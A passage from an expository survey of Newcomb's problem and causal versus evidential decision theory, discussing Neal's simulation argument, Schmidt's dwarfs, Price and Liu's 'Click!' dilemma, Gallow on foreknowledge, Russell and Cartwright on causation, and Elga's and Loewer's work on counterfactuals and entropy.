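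In Toronto, the link between your choice and the majority's might come from the climate, from genes that many residents share or from a book that sold well there. Neal thinks that if you knew the actual link, you would see that you should two-box. Since this holds for every possible link, he concludes that you should two-box even without knowing which one is real. He makes the same argument about the standard problem with a trait-based predictor, where there are more possible links and they are harder to picture. He suspects that some people who would smoke still take one box because of this obscurity, rather than any real difference between the cases.

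Ahmed rejects this kind of inference. Before you learn the link, your choice is evidence about the contents of the box, and afterwards it isn't, so he thinks these are different decision problems that can have different answers. He argues that assuming otherwise begs the question against EDT. His position is consistent, and Neal's bridge doesn't refute it. The impersonal case also lacks the record of richer one-boxers that makes the standard case persuasive. But it shows that the evidential argument for one-boxing doesn't need that record, since EDT favours one-boxing even when every one-boxer ends up with $1,000 less than every two-boxer.

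### If you might be the simulation

Neal changes his advice when the predictor is almost perfect. He thinks an accuracy of, say, 0.9999 would require simulating your thoughts and surroundings in detail, because your choice might depend on whether you recall an old memory or your pencil breaks. He notes that Lewis, in 1979, described simulation as the ideal predictive process without considering that the chooser might be in the simulation.

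Suppose the simulation is conscious and its experience is just like yours. When you deliberate, you can't tell whether you are the real participant or the simulated one, so Neal gives each possibility a credence of one half. If you are real, one-boxing costs the real participant $1,000. If you are simulated, it makes the predictor fill the real box, which brings the real participant $1,000,000. One-boxing's causal advantage is therefore

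0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 499,500

This calculation doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy or on any unusual kind of causation. The simulated choice comes before the prediction and causes it in the ordinary way. A two-boxer can accept the conclusion without changing her theory. Under FDT you would also one-box here, but the link between the two choices would be reason enough, whether or not the simulation was conscious.

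The argument assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. If functionalism is false and the simulation isn't conscious, you know you are the real participant, because you are conscious. Neal would then two-box, as he does with trait-based prediction. But the argument works even if you have little confidence in functionalism. If your credence in it is f, your credence that you are the simulation is f/2, and one-boxing is better under CDT when f is above about 0.002.

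It also assumes that you would care about the real participant even if you were the simulation. Neal grants that if you wouldn't, you should ignore the possibility that you are simulated, since the predictor will presumably end the simulation soon after you choose. You should then two-box under CDT and one-box under EDT, as usual. He finds such indifference bizarre, perhaps even incoherent. The real participant's thoughts are almost identical to yours, and you change from minute to minute anyway, so caring only about "me" would mean not caring about your own future self.

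The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because your future self will develop out of you, while the simulation and the real participant share only a past. Someone could consistently care about their future self but not about the real participant, and the selfish chooser in the Bomb case reasons this way. Still, one-boxing under CDT requires only a little concern for the participant. If you are equally likely to be the simulation or the participant, you should one-box as long as the participant's money matters to you at least a thousandth as much when you are the simulation as when you are the participant.

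Neal also recognizes that someone who doubts she is real may no longer be facing Newcomb's problem as usually stated, because she is unsure whether the boxes exist. If so, he thinks a version with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible. Quantum physics rules out an exact copy of a person's physical state, and nobody knows whether a coarser copy would make the same choice reliably enough. An artificial intelligence on an ordinary digital computer would be easy to copy exactly, but Neal sets that case aside, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs would be two conscious beings or one.

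### When everyone agrees on the mechanism

With a trapdoor, no dispute about the meaning of "causal" remains, and both theories favour one-boxing. With Neal's trait-based predictor, the two sides can agree on every cause and on what "causal" means, and disagree only about whether to choose by causal influence or by evidence. A dispute about meaning requires a case in which people know all the physical facts and still disagree about whether the choice influences the prediction.

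Schmidt (1998), in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, describes a deterministic world that obeys classical physics. You wake up to find two open boxes on your kitchen table. One contains a cheque for £1,000. The other contains a cheque for either £1,000,000 or nothing, too small for any human instrument to detect. Tiny beings called dwarfs left the second cheque. They measure the particles of your body so precisely that they can predict everything you will do for the next 24 hours, and they wrote the larger sum only if they predicted that you would leave the £1,000 behind. You have one minute to decide whether to take the £1,000.

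Schmidt would leave the money. He grants that a dwarf engineer could describe the case without backward causation, since an earlier arrangement of particles led to both the prediction and your choice. He calls this the mechanically oriented description. Humans can't follow the particles, so he thinks they would come to prefer an "anthropically oriented" description, in which the dwarfs wrote a million because you decided to leave the money. He concludes that, for human purposes, your choice influences the past.

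This influence can't produce a paradox because it reaches back at most 24 hours, and the dwarfs need 24 hours and one minute to affect anything large enough for a human to notice. They know what is on the cheque, but they can't tell you in time for you to defy their prediction.

Schmidt answers the objection that a common cause explains the correlation. He argues that in a deterministic world, the earlier state of the universe is a common cause of any two events, so a rule that denied causation wherever there was a common cause would rule out all causation. He is right about that rule, but standard CDT doesn't depend on it. On Lewis's ranking of possible worlds, the tiny cheque would still have been for the same amount if you had taken the £1,000, so standard CDT recommends taking it. Neal also finds no backward causation in the story, as he understands causation. He adds that Schmidt's paper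 refutes itself if its argument depends on the one-minute limit, because the paper took longer than a minute to write.

Schmidt's own case relies on two links between causing and acting, one of which concerns blame. Suppose the predictors are robots that kill a dwarf whenever they foresee that you will take the £1,000, and you know this and take it anyway. Schmidt expects a court to convict you of murder, and he thinks people are responsible only for what they cause. A two-boxer can answer that the dwarf was already dead when you chose, so leaving the money wouldn't have saved her. A two-boxer who still feels that you deserve punishment can blame you for being willing to take the money on those terms, without holding that you caused the death.

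The other link is between causes and means. You leave the £1,000 in order that the dwarfs will have written a million, and in ordinary life a means to an end is among its causes. But a two-boxer denies that leaving the £1,000 is a means to the million, because she thinks it only makes you £1,000 poorer. She and Schmidt agree on all the physical facts, so more physics won't settle whether it is a means. To show that it is, Schmidt needs an argument that doesn't already assume that leaving the money is rational.

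## Whether rational choice defines causation

Schmidt reasoned from means to causes. In *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, Price and Liu (2018) ask whether this is the right order. In ordinary cases, A causes B just when someone who wants B has a reason, other things being equal, to do A to get it. This could be because the causal link makes it rational to do A for the sake of B, or because the rationality of doing so makes the link causal.

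Price and Liu call the first answer objectivism and the second subjectivism. Subjectivism is one of the agency theories of causation, which explain cause and effect from the position of someone deciding what to do. Causal theorists usually assume objectivism. They think you should choose in light of your beliefs about causal relations, which don't depend on any theory of choice. A subjectivist can accept CDT's formulas but reads them in reverse, as an account of what it is to believe that one thing causes another.

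### Saying "Click!"

In 1954 the philosopher Michael Dummett imagined finding that whenever he said "Click!" before opening an envelope, it didn't contain a bill. He imagined continuing the practice for several months and finding no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would then be rational to say "Click!" so that the letter would not be a bill. You might object that the envelope either already contains a bill or doesn't, so saying the word is either useless or unnecessary. Dummett replied that he was claiming that saying the word prevents anyone from having sent a bill the day before, not that it turns a bill into a letter from a friend.

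Price and Liu turn this into a Newcomb problem by charging two pence for saying "Click!". Suppose a bill costs you 100 pence and half the envelopes you open in silence contain one. Under EDT, saying "Click!" is worth −2 and silence is worth 0.5 × (−100) = −50, so you should pay to say it. Under standard CDT, you hold fixed your credence x that there is a bill inside. Saying "Click!" is then worth −100x − 2 and silence is worth −100x, so you should stay silent.

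In 1954 Dummett called the link between the word and the missing bill "quasi-causal" rather than causal. He thought that a cause starts a process and its remote effects are later stages of that process, so no effect can come before its cause. By 1964 he was willing to speak of backward causation in cases like this. He thought acting for the sake of the past could make sense under either name, but calling the link causal reverses CDT's advice. If the word causes the absence of a bill, you should pay for the word under CDT too.

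### The dilemma for causal decision theory

Price and Liu build a dilemma on this change of name. Its steps are:

1. Under CDT, you should choose the act that would best bring about what you want, so you need a test for whether one thing brings about another.
2. In a disputed case, two people can agree on every observed correlation but use different tests. Only one of them counts the link between act and outcome as causal, so they make opposite choices.
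3. A test for causation either relies on facts about which choices are rational or it doesn't.
4. If it doesn't, you can ask why choice should obey it. Suppose the test is that causes come before their effects. Someone with months of bill-free post can ask why that rule should stop him from saying "Click!".
5. If it does, you need to know which choice is rational before you know what causes what. CDT then can't settle a dispute about which choice is rational.

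Price and Liu think step 4 applies to any independent test a causal theorist might propose. You only have to imagine a reliable correlation that fails the test but seems as useful as saying "Click!". They also think anyone who accepts step 5 will probably end up accepting EDT. If you explain causation through rational choice, you can't explain rational choice through causation, and they presume the evidential account is the only alternative.

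That presumption is open to question, because a subjectivist could start from particular judgements about choice, such as Nozick's verdict on the man whose father was either S or T, and fit both causation and decision theory to them. Step 4 also raises a question but doesn't show that it is unanswerable. Still, a causal theorist who relies on time order or some other objective test needs to answer it.

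### Why counterfactuals don't help

A causal theorist may say that the answer depends on what would have happened if you had kept quiet. There would still have been no bill, and you would have been tuppence richer.

Dummett discussed this reply in 1986. In his example, a psychologist has put either £10 or £1,000 in each of two boxes, depending on a prediction. Smith opens both boxes and gets £20. He says he would have got no more than £10 if he had opened only one. Jones answers that if Smith had opened only one, the psychologist would have put £1,000 in each. Dummett granted that Smith might have the better grasp of how people use such sentences, but denied that this made Smith's choice rational.

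Price and Liu think Dummett conceded too much. Our ordinary idea of rationality may depend on the same sentences. Perhaps an act is rational only if you can't know in advance that, once you've done it, you would have done better by doing something else. In their view, Jones should insist that his own counterfactual is true. If Smith says the past would have been the same whatever he did, Jones can ask why that rule should govern choice. If Smith says his counterfactual is the one that leads to rational choices, he assumes what he needs to prove.

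Lewis's ranking of possible worlds doesn't avoid this problem. It relies on laws and matching facts, so one can still ask why an exact match with the past should matter to someone making a decision. The complaint also goes further than Horgan's, because Horgan granted that one-boxers use backtracking counterfactuals, whereas Jones can say he is reasoning from cause to effect, even though the effect came first.

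### The comparison with chance

Chance, or objective probability, raises a similar question. Does a high chance of rain make it rational to expect rain, or is a chance simply whatever makes such an expectation rational? Lewis thought that chances were real but that nothing deserved the name unless knowledge of it could guide your credences. He stated the connection in his Principal Principle. Let X be the proposition that the chance of A is x, and let E be any other admissible evidence. Your initial credences should then satisfy

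Cr(A | X & E) = x

If you know that a coin is fair, your credence in heads should therefore be 0.5. Lewis allowed an exception for inadmissible evidence, such as a reliable crystal ball. If it shows the coin landing tails, you should expect tails, even though the chance is still 0.5. The philosopher Ned Hall preferred to keep the principle without exceptions and say that the chances are unusual in such a case. Lewis and Hall would make the same bets, and Price and Liu think a subjectivist about causation has the same two options.

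| Position | Fair coin, crystal ball shows tails | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the usual concept and allow exceptions | The chance is one half, but bet on tails | Your choice doesn't cause the prediction, but one-box |
| Change the concept and keep the rule | The chance isn't one half, so bet on tails | Your choice causes the prediction, so one-box |
| Keep both the usual concept and the rule | The chance is one half, so accept even odds on heads | Your choice doesn't cause the prediction, so two-box |

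As far as Price and Liu know, nobody takes the last position about chance, but it is the orthodox position about causation.

To complete the comparison, they need a conditional counterpart of credence that favours neither theory. They define it as how far you are disposed to act as if an outcome depended on your act. CDT is then the claim that these dispositions should follow your causal beliefs, just as credences should follow known chances. This explains why causal beliefs guide action, since guiding action is part of what makes them causal. But one-boxers and two-boxers differ in these dispositions, and a neutral definition can't show whose are rational.

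### Supernatural information

In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011, published 2012), Price argues that Lewis's view of crystal balls conflicts with his two-boxing. In his example, God offers you a free bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads pays $100, and a correct bet on tails pays $50. Satan, who can see the future, truthfully adds that the coin lands tails about 99% of the time when you bet and about half the time when you don't.

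Heads is worth $50 and tails $25 if you go by the chances, but $1 and $49.50 if you use Satan's information. Under Lewis's policy on inadmissible evidence, tails is the better bet. If you may also decline to bet, Price argues, Satan's information is conditional on your act, so Lewis's version of CDT excludes it and recommends heads. It would be odd if an option nobody wants changed which bet was better.

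However, the information still makes some difference under CDT. If b is your credence that you will bet, your unconditional credence in heads is 0.01b + 0.5(1 − b). Heads has the higher causal value only if this is above one third, so b must be below about 0.34. The bet is free, so you should be almost certain that you will take it, in which case you should choose tails under CDT too.

Price has another case that is harder for Lewis. God will put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if a fair coin lands tails at midnight and nothing if it lands heads. You get the box either way, and you choose now whether to take an extra $1,000. Satan tells you that the coin lands tails for 99% of people who leave the $1,000 and heads for 99% of those who take it. The evidential values are the familiar 990,000 for leaving it and 11,000 for taking it. If you hold fixed how the coin will land, taking it is better by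 1,000.

Lewis proposed that dependency hypotheses describe chances, and here there is only one such hypothesis, that the coin is fair whatever you do. His formula therefore reduces to V(A & fair), which uses your credences conditional on the act. Those credences reflect Satan's information, so the formula recommends leaving the $1,000. It recommended buying a ticket on a hunch for the same reason. Lewis set such cases aside as extraordinary. Price replies that Newcomb's problem is extraordinary too, so it's unclear why we should trust CDT there.

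### Defining causes by an agent's evidence

Price proposes that B causally depends on A if and only if an expert agent deciding whether to do A would take P(B | A) to differ from P(B). He calls the view EviCausalism. If your choice in Newcomb's problem really gives you this kind of evidence about the prediction, then on this view it causes the prediction, and CDT and EDT both recommend one-boxing. Someone who prefers the usual meaning of "cause" can keep it, but Price thinks she should then treat the case as an exception to CDT.

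One objection is that there were causes before there were agents. Price agrees that there were, and compares this with Lewis's view that there were chances before any creature had credences. On Price's view, saying that an ancient earthquake caused a flood describes a relation that an agent could have used, even if no agent existed. The definition may also seem circular, because deciding to "bring about" A sounds causal. A subjectivist can reduce this worry by letting A be the act itself, since you can decide to say a word without a theory of what it will cause.

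The smoking gene is a more serious test. Smoking correlates with the gene, so the definition might seem to imply that you can cause yourself to lack the gene by giving up cigarettes. Price agrees that this would be absurd, but answers that someone who gives up smoking for this reason has misjudged her evidence. If people were assigned at random to smoke or abstain, both groups would have the gene equally often, so abstaining would bring no benefit to make up for the lost pleasure.

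Price thinks an agent should use the same probabilities when she chooses for herself. His test therefore divides Newcomb problems by how the prediction works.

| Case | Would random assignment remove the correlation? | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking gene | Yes | Smoke |
| Prediction from people's traits | Yes | Two-box |
| A seer who foresees even random choices | No | One-box |

So his view supports one-boxing only if the predictor has something like supernatural foresight. With Neal's trait-based predictor, he would side with the two-boxers.

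To justify the test, Price argues that you can't treat your choice as correlated with anything you might know before making it, because if you did know it, you could choose whatever would break the correlation. Philosophers call this "bilking". The argument is doubtful when you don't know the earlier state. In Neal's smoking case, a hidden lesion affects which decision rule people follow, so an agent who doesn't know whether she has the lesion can learn something about her brain from her choice, even though she could break the correlation if she knew. The argument may also rule out too much, including a correlation between your choice and the contents of the opaque box, because someone could in principle look inside before choosing.

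### What objective causation explains

A causal theorist can use the smoking gene to make a positive argument for objectivism. In that example, abstaining from smoking is a useless way to avoid cancer because the gene causes both the smoking and the disease. The causal facts explain why one plan works and another fails, which is why we need a concept of causation in addition to correlation. Nancy Cartwright made this argument about effective strategies in 1979. If we define causes as whatever makes plans effective, we seem to lose this explanation of why they work.

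Price and Liu reply that the absence of a causal link can explain why a plan fails only if the failure is a separate fact, one we can recognize without assuming the disputed causal facts. The smoking case meets this condition, since people who give up smoking for fear of the gene get cancer as often as smokers and miss the pleasure of smoking. In Newcomb's problem, the corresponding comparison favours one-boxers, who get rich.

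This reply shows that we can sometimes discover which plans work before we know why, but not that their success makes the links causal. An infection explains a fever even if you recognize the fever without knowing about the infection. The objectivist can therefore still hold that causation explains why plans work. But the people who choose as she recommends in Newcomb's problem are poorer, so she can't cite their results as the success that causation explains. She has to say that two-boxing is effective because it adds $1,000 to whatever is there, and Price and Liu dispute that description.

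### Decisions with foreknowledge

Gallow argues in *Decision and foreknowledge* that foreknowledge poses no new threat to CDT. He defines foreknowledge as knowledge of future events that those events cause, as when an oracle perceives the future and tells you about it.

Suppose you can bet on a fair coin, winning $100 if it lands heads and losing $50 if it lands tails. The oracle tells you that it will land tails. If CDT used only the chances, the bet would be worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, and you would have to make a bet you knew you would lose. Gallow avoids this by holding fixed everything that is causally independent of your act, including how the coin lands, when you suppose a different act. This is how we ordinarily judge counterfactuals. If you refuse a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads, you would have won if you had bet, although the chance of heads was only one half.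 With tails held fixed, the bet is worth −$50, and you should refuse it.

This rule lets a causal theorist respect inadmissible evidence and still two-box. In the case of God's million-dollar coin, it favours taking the extra $1,000. It therefore removes the conflict that Price found in Lewis's position, but it requires giving up Lewis's proposal that dependency hypotheses describe only chances.

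In another case, Santa has left a toy for either you or your sister and coal for the other. You can put a decorative sticker on either gift. The oracle says that the gift with the sticker will contain the toy. Under EDT, you should put the sticker on your own gift, while under CDT it doesn't matter where you put it. Gallow thinks the temptation to put it on your own gift comes from confusing control over your beliefs with control over the world. You can give yourself evidence that you have the toy, but you can't change what Santa wrapped.

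To dispel the illusion, he asks you to imagine that your sister is choosing and that you can see inside the gifts. She offers $90 for permission to put the sticker on hers. Whether you see a toy or coal in her gift, she appears to be wasting her money. A causal theorist can therefore answer step 4 of the dilemma by saying that choice should obey the objective test because a better-informed adviser would always agree with it.

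But you can't defer to every better-informed adviser. Someone who already knows whether a student will pass her exam could tell her that, given the result, she'll have more fun if she doesn't study. To exclude that advice, we have to bar the adviser from relying on facts that the student can influence. This restriction uses the disputed notion of influence, so appealing to the adviser can't independently justify that notion. An evidentialist would instead exclude facts that a person's choice is evidence about, including the contents of the gifts.

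An oracle can also make CDT's advice depend on what you expect to do. In one example, a pauper must fight a battle and can spend his savings on armour. His chance of survival is 90% with armour and 10% without it. The oracle tells him that he will survive but doesn't tell him whether he will buy the armour. Lewis wrote in a 1982 letter that he had "no idea" whether buying it would be rational.

Let survival be worth 10 to the pauper and his savings 1, and let b be his credence that he will buy. If he is going to buy the armour, he will survive with it, so buying is worth 10. If he isn't, buying would expose him to the usual 10% risk, so it is worth 9. Not buying is worth 11 if he won't buy, but only 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2 if he will. The causal values are:

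- Buying: 10b + 9(1 − b) = 9 + b
- Not buying: 2b + 11(1 − b) = 11 − 9b

Buying is better than not buying if b is above 0.2, and worse if b is below 0.2. Gallow regards this dependence on the agent's predictions as a fault in CDT, but he points out that CDT has the same fault in Death in Damascus, which involves no foreknowledge. He also disputes that the pauper will survive "no matter what", because if the pauper buys the armour, it may be the reason he survives.

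Gallow makes a good case that foreknowledge adds no new problem. But Price and Liu's dilemma remains, because it already arises in Newcomb's original problem. Gallow assumes that the sticker has no influence on Santa's earlier choice. The philosopher John Roberts argues that it does, and calling the sticker merely decorative doesn't settle which of them is right.

### Newspapers from tomorrow

In *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) defend two-boxing against both Price and Nikk Effingham. In one of Effingham's cases, you travel back in time to an archaeological dig where you may keep what you find. Tomorrow's newspaper reports that someone with one thumb will find a statue that you value more than your thumb. Everyone at the dig seems to have both thumbs, and you have hedge clippers. Effingham thinks you should cut off a thumb, and that a causal theorist should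 agree, because finding the statue depends counterfactually on having one thumb.

Effingham supports this by considering a bet that a time traveller will kill his grandfather before his parent is conceived. You shouldn't bet on the traveller's success, however healthy he is and however good his gun, because success is impossible. Effingham concludes that in time-travel cases, you should count any possible world as closer than an impossible one, even if it contains a remarkable accident.

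Bourne and Caddick Bourne reply that this isn't enough to justify the clippers. If you hold fixed that the finder has one thumb, it follows that you won't find the statue with two thumbs, but not that you would find it with one, since someone else might lose a thumb and find it. If you also hold fixed that everyone else keeps both thumbs, it follows that you will find the statue and lose a thumb. You can then keep digging and regret the coming accident, without causing it yourself.

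Bourne and Caddick Bourne give a more general reply to Price, who thinks a one-boxer can silence her critics by denying that she would have had another $1,000 if she had two-boxed. They answer that two-boxers never needed her to accept their counterfactuals. They compare the dispute to a man who doesn't believe in bad luck, walks under a ladder and immediately has a series of mishaps. He looks ridiculous beside his superstitious friend, but he didn't choose badly. Similarly, a two-boxer with $1,000 looks absurd to a one-boxer, and a one-boxer who leaves $1,000 behind looks absurd to a two-boxer, but neither is irrational by her own standard. This defends the two-boxer against the charge that her position is muddled. But one-boxers reliably end up richer, whereas the superstitious friend has no record of better luck, so the two-boxer still needs a reason to prefer her own standard.

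## Whether physics supplies the causal relation the dispute needs

A two-boxer could defend her standard more easily if it followed a relation that physicists find in the world. Standard CDT needs that relation to run from your act to its later outcome but not to the earlier prediction. Price quotes James Joyce's summary of what causal theorists agree on, that the probability of an outcome under a supposed act should reflect your judgement about your ability to influence events by doing it. A physical basis for this ability would have to settle both what connects a cause to its effect and which of the two is the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) treats these as separate questions.

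### Russell's case against causes

Russell (1912), in *On the Notion of Cause*, denied that physics contains any such relation. He called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age".

Russell began with everyday causal claims, such as that putting a penny in a machine causes a ticket to come out. Some time must pass between the two events, and an earthquake in that time could upset the machine. To guarantee the ticket, you would have to add to the cause that there is no earthquake and that nothing else interferes. The cause would then include the whole environment, which will almost certainly never recur, so "same cause, same effect" would have no cases to apply to.

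Advanced sciences use equations rather than statements of cause and effect. Given the positions and velocities of a set of gravitating bodies at one instant, you can in principle calculate their positions at any earlier or later instant. The formula doesn't identify one event as a cause and another as its effect, and the future determines the past in the same sense that the past determines the future.

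If Russell is right, fundamental physics lacks both things CDT needs. The laws relate the whole state of the world when you choose to its whole state when the being made its prediction. They don't link your act to the opaque box in particular, and they work in both directions. Russell even accepted a backtracking counterfactual. He argued that our present wishes depend on the past, so if they were different, the past would be different too. In his view, the only reason we can't affect the past is that we define an effect as something that comes after its cause.

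Russell allowed a weaker sense of "cause", in which any sufficiently frequent sequence counts, so that night causes day. This sense doesn't help a two-boxer, because people who take one box regularly leave with a million, and so one-boxing would count as causing them to get it.

### Cartwright's reply

Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, agreed with Russell that nobody can derive causal laws from laws of association, which only tell us how often things occur together, but she thought we need both. In her first example, TIAA, a company that insures college teachers, wrote to her that its policyholders live longer on average than customers of commercial insurers, but that buying a policy wouldn't make her live longer. Cartwright thought there is an objective fact about whether a strategy works, such as buying a policy to live longer, and that the association alone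 doesn't settle it.

She illustrated the problem with smoking and exercise. Suppose smoking causes heart disease, exercise prevents it, and smokers exercise more than other people. With some invented figures:

| | Smokers with heart disease | Non-smokers with heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| People who exercise | 10% | 5% |
| People who don't | 40% | 30% |
| Everyone, if 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers exercise | 16% | 25% |

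Smoking looks protective in the last row, although it is harmful in both of the others. Cartwright therefore proposed that C causes E if and only if C raises the probability of E in every situation that is alike in all other causal factors for E. Her test for strategies uses the same idea. Let each K be a full description of the other causal factors for a goal G. Then S is an effective strategy for G when

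Σ P(G | S & K) × P(K) > Σ P(G | K) × P(K)

The result depends on which factors go into K. When Berkeley's graduate school was accused of discriminating against women, a study found that most departments admitted women at about the same rate as men, and that women tended to apply to departments that rejected more people. Cartwright thought this was a relevant defence because applying to a crowded department causes rejection. It would have been no defence if the difference in admission rates had disappeared when applicants were divided by roller-skating skill. Choosing the right division requires causal knowledge, and she concluded that if strategies are objectively good or bad, causal laws must be objective too.

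Cartwright's formula has the same structure as the one Skyrms used for Newcomb's problem, and it leads to the same advice. A full box is a causal factor for leaving with the million. Once you hold the contents fixed, the probability of getting the million is 1 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty, whichever choice you make, so one-boxing isn't an effective way to get it. But Cartwright excludes anything the supposed cause produces from K, the set of factors held fixed, so you can include the contents only if you already know that your act doesn't produce them.

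Her definition of causation allows a later factor to cause an earlier one if it raises the earlier one's probability with all other causes held fixed, though she doubted that anyone would find a convincing case. If the predictor has read your disposition, your act fails this test because it makes no further difference to the prediction once you hold the disposition fixed. If a seer foresees choices without relying on any common cause, your act passes, and you should one-box. Price's alternative separates these cases in much the same way.

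The test works less well for an exact copy. The obvious factor to hold fixed is the program you share with the copy. But if that program determines both choices, you can't choose differently while it stays the same, so the test has nothing to compare.

The philosopher Hartry Field opens *Causation in a physical world* (2003) with the clash between Russell and Cartwright. Russell was writing about fundamental physics. Cartwright relied on more ordinary science, such as the search for the causes of cancer, and inferred that the fundamental theories are incomplete. According to *Causal Realism and the Laws of Nature* (2022), Field has suggested that reconciling their arguments is the central problem in the metaphysics of causation. Both can be right if causal facts are not fundamental but hold because of fundamental physical facts. Loewer, in *Counterfactuals and the second law*, describes this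 position as still open after Russell. A two-boxer who takes it has to say which physical facts make causal claims true.

### Conserved quantities

In the 1990s the philosophers Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe tried to define causation in terms of the quantities that physical laws conserve, such as energy, momentum and electric charge. In Dowe's version, a causal process is the history of an object that has a conserved quantity. A causal interaction occurs when two such histories meet and the objects exchange a conserved quantity, as when one billiard ball hits another and passes on momentum.

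Your hand passes momentum to the boxes you pick up, which connects your act to your payoff. The problem for the two-boxer is that similar exchanges connect your act to the prediction. If the predictor scanned your brain, energy passed between your brain and the scanner, and your brain later sent signals to your hand. A chain of exchanges therefore runs from your hand back to your brain, then to the scanner and the opaque box. To exclude this chain, the two-boxer has to add that a cause can't act backwards along it. That rule doesn't follow from conservation, which requires only that one object gains what the other loses.

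Even with a direction added, exchanges are a poor guide to what you can influence. A prisoner who stays silent may pass nothing to his interrogator, yet his silence affects his sentence. In Hedden's example of the two rocks, your rock passes momentum to the window, but the window would have broken anyway. The theory fits what Gallow calls token causation better than it fits the influence CDT needs.

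If someone on the other side of the universe built your copy independently, you and the copy exchange nothing. On this theory, your choices are therefore unconnected, and CDT advises you to confess. If someone made the copy by scanning you, a chain leads from you back in time to the scan and then forward to the copy. You again need a direction of causation to rule out that chain as a connection between your choices.

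### Light cones

Relativity sets a limit on causal connections, since no signal can travel faster than light. The events that a signal from your choice could reach form its future light cone, and the events from which a signal could have reached you form its past light cone. No signal can pass between your choice and an event outside both cones. Observers moving at different speeds can disagree about whether such an event happens before or after your choice.

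Light takes about four hours to travel from Earth to Neptune, so if your copy on Neptune chooses within four hours of you, no signal from either choice can affect the other. If causation can't travel faster than light, then your silence doesn't cause the copy's silence, although correlations between entangled particles complicate the step from "no signal" to "no causation".

In Newcomb's problem, the prediction is in the past light cone of your choice, so a signal could have travelled from one to the other. The geometry of the cones is the same if you swap past and future. Relativity therefore permits a causal link between them but doesn't determine its direction. It also doesn't determine whether there is a link at all, because you make no noticeable difference to most of what happens in your future light cone.

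### The low-entropy past

Neither candidate supplies a direction, but many familiar processes have one. Ice melts in warm water, for example, but nobody sees it form there. According to the second law of thermodynamics, which generalizes from such cases, the entropy of an isolated system almost never decreases. To define entropy, physicists distinguish a system's microstate, which specifies every particle, from its macrostate, which specifies only large-scale quantities such as temperature and density. On the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's account, a macrostate has high entropy if a large range of microstates would realize it.

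Boltzmann explained melting by showing that almost all the microstates of a glass of water with a half-melted ice cube lead to more melting. But the underlying laws work equally well in reverse, so the same reasoning implies that almost all of those microstates came from a state with higher entropy. This leads to the absurd conclusion that the ice cube almost certainly formed by itself out of lukewarm water.

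The philosopher David Albert and Loewer avoid this result, following an idea of Boltzmann's, by adding two claims to the dynamical laws:

- **The Past Hypothesis**: the universe began in a particular macrostate with very low entropy.
- **The probability postulate**: every microstate compatible with that beginning is equally likely, on the standard way of measuring ranges of microstates.

Loewer counts both as laws, because they add a great deal of information to physics at little cost in simplicity.

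The Past Hypothesis also helps explain why we have records of the past and none of the future. A footprint shows that someone walked along a beach, but only if the sand was damp beforehand. Albert calls the dampness a ready condition, and he thinks the low-entropy beginning plays that role for the universe. Because the present contains so many records, its macrostate is compatible with many futures and far fewer pasts.

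### Gretta's egg

Lewis hoped to get the direction of counterfactuals from a ranking of possible worlds that doesn't mention past or future. The ranking favours worlds that share our past because, he thought, a tiny miracle is enough to make a world depart from actual history, while only a huge one could make a world with a different past converge with it.

Elga argues that this is false. At 8:00 Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan, and by 8:05 it has cooked. Lewis would say that a world in which she never cracked it could match ours from 8:05 on only through an enormous miracle, which would have to create false traces such as her memories, the bits of egg on the pan and perhaps a neighbour's videotape. But if you run the actual world backwards from 8:05, air waves and vibrations in the pan converge with perfect timing to uncook the egg and throw it up into its shell. If you first shift a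 few molecules in the pan, the vibrations no longer converge, and the disruption spreads. The egg then stays in the pan, and as you go further back, it cools and rots.

In this world, played forwards, a puddle of rotten slime forms in the pan, slowly turns fresh, warms up and comes to look as though Gretta had just cooked it. Every memory and record of her cracking the egg is false, but extremely unlikely but lawful processes produced them, without a large miracle. The world matches ours exactly after 8:05 and contains only one small miracle, so Lewis has no reason to count it as less similar to ours than a world that matches ours before 8:00.

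Elga notes that causal decision theory relies on the asymmetry that Lewis's ranking fails to deliver. The theory needs your choice to make a difference to the future but not to the prediction. Suppose you took both boxes, and consider what would have happened if you had taken only one. In a world like the one with the egg, you take one box, and minutes later everything matches the actual world, including the money in your pocket and your memory of taking two. The past is very different, and there may have been no predictor in it. If such worlds are among the nearest, your choice makes no lasting difference to the future, and nothing guarantees that the prediction would have been the same.

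Loewer's first repair counts the Past Hypothesis and the probability postulate among the laws that nearby worlds should respect. The world with the self-assembling egg has a high-entropy past, so it now ranks as less close. *Fried Eggs, Thermodynamics, and the Special Sciences* similarly proposes counting the laws of the special sciences, including the second law of thermodynamics.

Loewer doubts that his repair is enough. There may be worlds that start with low entropy, match ours until just before some act, and then diverge through one small miracle. If their molecules happened to move in just the right way, no trace of the act would remain, and another small miracle could return these worlds to our history. Such worlds would be extremely improbable, but Lewis's ranking does not depend on probability, and a single one would be enough to make its results wrong.

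### Supposing a decision

Loewer therefore replaces the ranking with probabilities. He treats a decision as an event in the brain too small to show up in the macrostate, so that the macrostate at time t, M(t), leaves several decisions open. He then proposes that "if I were to decide on D at t, the probability of B would be x" is true when

P(B | M(t) & D) = x

The probabilities come from the Past Hypothesis, the statistical postulate and the dynamical laws. Past and future don't appear in the formula, but different decisions can lead to very different macroscopic futures while barely changing the probability of the recorded past. If the president decides to press the button, a nuclear war becomes likely, but the probability that Rome had emperors doesn't change.

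This gives standard CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem. A stack of banknotes is part of the macrostate, so the probability that the box is full is 1 or 0 whatever you decide. You don't know which macrostate is actual, but two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing in each. Possible macrostates play the role here of Lewis's dependency hypotheses.

However, Loewer assumes that all the decisions open to you are equally likely given the macrostate. That doesn't fit this case, because if the box is empty and the predictor is 99% accurate, you will very likely take both boxes. The formula still works as long as each decision has a nonzero probability. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing has zero probability when the box is empty, so the formula gives no value for it.

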